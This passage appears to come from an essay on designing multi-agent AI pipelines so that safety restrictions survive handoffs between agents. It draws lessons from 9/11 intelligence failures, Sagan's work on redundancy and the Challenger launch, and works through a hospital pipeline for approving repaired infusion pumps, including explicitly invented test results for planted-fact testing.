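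White House officials who reviewed the case found that analysts at both the CIA and the counterterrorism center could have seen all the key information. The Senate's intelligence committee counted 14 points of failure, a few of which were still failures to share information, such as CIA reports that went out only after the attack. But most of the facts were already available to the same analysts, in a large volume of other material, and nobody had the job of following up each lead. The center later created a "pursuit group" to do that. In the terms of Halpern and Moses, the 2004 reforms gave the agencies something closer to a shared memory, and the pursuit group was an attempt at fact discovery.

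The agencies also made it easier to put people on watchlists, which had its own drawback. According to documents that The Intercept published in 2014, the no-fly list had grown more than tenfold, to about 47,000 names.

### When another safeguard makes things worse

The CIA and the counterterrorism center had overlapping duties on purpose, so that one could catch what the other missed. The political scientist Scott Sagan had already warned that such arrangements can backfire, first in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and then in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He describes three ways this can happen:

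- A new safeguard can cause a failure itself or share a weakness with the old ones. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a Michigan nuclear reactor as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.
- People can do less because they assume that somebody else is checking.
- People can take bigger risks because they feel protected. Thiokol's managers, for example, counted on the second O-ring when they argued for launching in the cold.

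The second problem can make two reviewers worse than one. A reviewer who works alone and misses 10% of faults does better than two who relax and miss 35% each, because about 12% of faults (0.35²) will get past both. Two reviewers do better only if each misses less than about 32%, the square root of 0.1.

Defenders of redundancy reply that this depends on how independent the safeguards are. Two reviewers with separate evidence, separate training and no reason to rely on each other should still catch far more errors than one. Sagan doesn't really disagree, since he objects to adding safeguards without asking whether they are independent. Shared errors make it hard to get independent judgement from AI reviewers. Independent effort should be easier to get, because a designer needn't tell a reviewer agent that another agent will check the same work, whereas guards at a nuclear plant know they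 have colleagues.

The effect of adding a component also depends on whether it can permit an action by itself or only block one. If ten agents can each release a pump, and each has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous one, the chance that at least one will is nearly 10%. If all ten must agree, extra agents can only reduce the chance of a wrong release, though they also delay more safe pumps. A safer pipeline will therefore have many components that can block an action and very few that can permit it.

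### A pipeline for approving repaired pumps

Suppose the hospital uses a pipeline to decide when a repaired infusion pump can go back to the wards. A retriever finds the documents. Agent A reads the pump's service record, and Agent B reads the manufacturer's safety notices. A summarizer turns their handoffs into a recommendation, a reviewer checks it, and an executor marks the pump as available.

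One pump has come back from repair running version 4.1, the software with the alarm fault. According to the manufacturer's notice, nobody should connect a patient to such a pump until an engineer has updated the software and tested the alarm.

| Component | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Cuts long records off at a fixed length | Returns complete entries and lists any it left out |
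| Agent A | Reports a successful repair and omits the software version | Always reports the model, serial number and software version |
| Agent B | Mentions a notice about "some software versions" | Asks A for the version and finds that the notice applies |
| Summarizer | Writes that the pump passed its tests and that a general notice exists | Copies the restriction word for word and checks the rest against the full records |
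| Reviewer | Sees nothing wrong with the summary and approves it | Reads the records and decides before it sees the summary |
| Executor | Releases the pump | Can't release the pump until an engineer lifts the restriction |

Every component in the first design works in a fairly reasonable way, and even the retriever's fixed cut is common. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The software around the model removed the ends of 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window. One list reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. A software version on the last page of a service record could be lost in the same way.

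In the redesign, Agent B's handoff has five fields.

| Field | What Agent B writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | This pump runs version 4.1, which can stop without sounding an alarm |
| Source | The last page of the service record, and the second paragraph of the notice |
| Doubt | The version comes from the service record, and nobody has checked it on the pump |
| What it forbids | Releasing this pump for use on patients |
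| Who can lift it | The duty engineer, after updating the software and testing the alarm |

The fourth field, the instruction to stop, has the most effect on what the executor does. In their experiments on requirements that turn into caveats, Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs but left out one element at a time. Executors still took the forbidden action in 7.0% of runs without the instruction to stop, but in none when the missing element was the unmet condition, the responsible person or the safe alternative. A fixed format also helps keep summarizers from weakening a restriction. When they had to keep the format, they weakened only 27.8% of the blockers, instead of nearly all, and executors took no forbidden actions.

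The last field is there because restrictions should end when the reason for them ends. A restriction that nobody can lift will keep good pumps off the wards, and staff will find a way around it. But lifting restrictions must not become a habit, as it did when Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the O-rings six times in a row. In the redesign, an engineer can lift a restriction for only one pump at a time and must attach the result of the alarm test.

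Ordinary code checks for open restrictions and blocks the release if there are any, so the executor doesn't have to interpret any of this. Sun and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the executor could see a simulated lookup of its permissions, and the executor took no forbidden actions.

The reviewer can search the service records and notices directly, including pages that A and B didn't cite. The pipeline saves the reviewer's decision before showing it the summary, so a mistake in the summary can't change that decision. If the decision and the summary disagree, the pipeline sends the disagreement to a person.

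Agents A and B and the reviewer can each send a restriction straight to the duty engineer without the summarizer's agreement. The hospital sets the threshold for escalating by weighing the consequences of an error against those of an escalation. The engineer must answer the question as asked, by lifting the restriction, keeping it or asking for something specific. If the engineer doesn't answer within four hours, the message goes to the engineer's manager, and the pump stays blocked in the meantime. Columbia's engineers mistook the answer to someone else's request for the answer to their own. They would have discovered the mistake if each request had required its own reply.

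The agents have to reply to the pipeline too. In one set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, 98 of 554 worker agents handed over nothing, which looked the same as if they had found nothing. Agent B must therefore state which notices it searched, even when none applies.

### Testing the design with planted facts

The hospital can find out where the pipeline loses facts by planting some. It prepares 200 test cases in which a service record shows version 4.1, and follows that fact across each boundary. The fact is omitted if the next component never receives it, and weakened if it arrives but no longer forbids the release. It is received and ignored if a component has it in full and approves the pump anyway. Here are some invented results for the first design:

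| Boundary | Cases with the fact intact before | Omitted | Weakened | Received and ignored | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever to Agent A | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Agent A to summarizer | 180 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Summarizer to reviewer | 90 | 9 | 36 | 0 | 45 |
| Reviewer to executor | 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

The pipeline stops only 40 of the 200 dangerous pumps. If Agent A never omitted the fact, and the later components lost facts at the same rates as before, the pipeline would stop 80. Fixing only the reviewer, so that it never ignored the fact, would raise the total to just 45. Somebody who saw only the total of 40 might still blame the reviewer, because it is the last check.

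Testers should save both what each tool produced and what the model received. Sehgal and colleagues point out that an ordinary log contains only the delivered version, so nobody can find the loss by reading the log.

Testers can also miss a loss if they check only the final answers. In a controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues arranged the data so that the cut removed the faulty program from every list the agent requested. They expected accuracy to fall, but the agent named the right program in all 15 runs, because the program was so active that it also appeared in other tables. The agent made a median of 76 tool calls instead of 53 and ran twice as many computations. In a real trace with a less conspicuous fault, the cut deleted all 128 relevant records. The agent was right in none of five runs with the cut and in three of six without it. These runs are too few to settle how much the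 cut reduces accuracy, but they suggest that testers should plant some facts that appear in only one place.

The hospital also needs test cases where the pipeline should release the pump, because otherwise a pipeline that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Some of these cases should have harmless software, and others should have a restriction that an engineer has properly lifted.

Even if the redesign stops all 200 dangerous pumps, its true miss rate could still be about 1.5%, since a pipeline with that miss rate would stop all 200 about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰). The hospital can also plant only the kinds of fact that somebody has thought of. Agent A now always reports the software version, so it will do well when the test plants software versions. A good test would also include several facts that have no field of their own, such as a technician's remark that the pump smelled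 of burning.

### What the measures cost

Suppose the hospital repairs 100 pumps a week, of which one is dangerous, and the redesign wrongly blocks 2% of the others. The duty engineer then has about three pumps to check each week, two of which are safe. At 20 minutes each, the checks take an hour, and a ward may wait longer for a pump it needs. Reading the records takes more work. If the full records are 300 pages long, the summarizer and the reviewer must each read roughly 200,000 tokens per decision, and long contexts cause errors of their own.

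| Measure | Main cost | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Field for what a finding forbids, enforced by code | Safe pumps held back by a mistaken entry | Experiments by Sun and colleagues, though not with enforcement by code |
| Field for doubt | A few more lines in each handoff | Shi and colleagues' test on one small model |
| Field for sources | A few more lines, and time to check them | Analogy with Directive 206 |
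| Agent B asks before it searches | One more exchange per pump | Chu and Shen's tests on fairly small models |
| Summarizer works from the full records | A much longer context | Liu's experiments in small artificial worlds |
| Reviewer decides before seeing the summary | A second full reading, and more disagreements to resolve | Partly Gong and colleagues' experiments, and partly analogy with NASA's reviews |
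| Direct escalation with a required reply | The engineer's time, and pumps that wait for an answer | Analogy with NASA's dissent procedure |
| Planted facts | Several hundred test runs after each major change | The method Sehgal and colleagues used on one agent |

None of these experiments tested the measures together, and Sagan's warning applies to the combination. The summarizer may check less carefully if its instructions mention a reviewer, and the duty engineer may start lifting restrictions without much thought after a month of false alarms. The hospital can measure the first effect by removing the mention of a reviewer from half of the test runs. It can measure the second by occasionally adding a planted case to the engineer's queue, with a safeguard that keeps the pump off the wards whatever the engineer decides.
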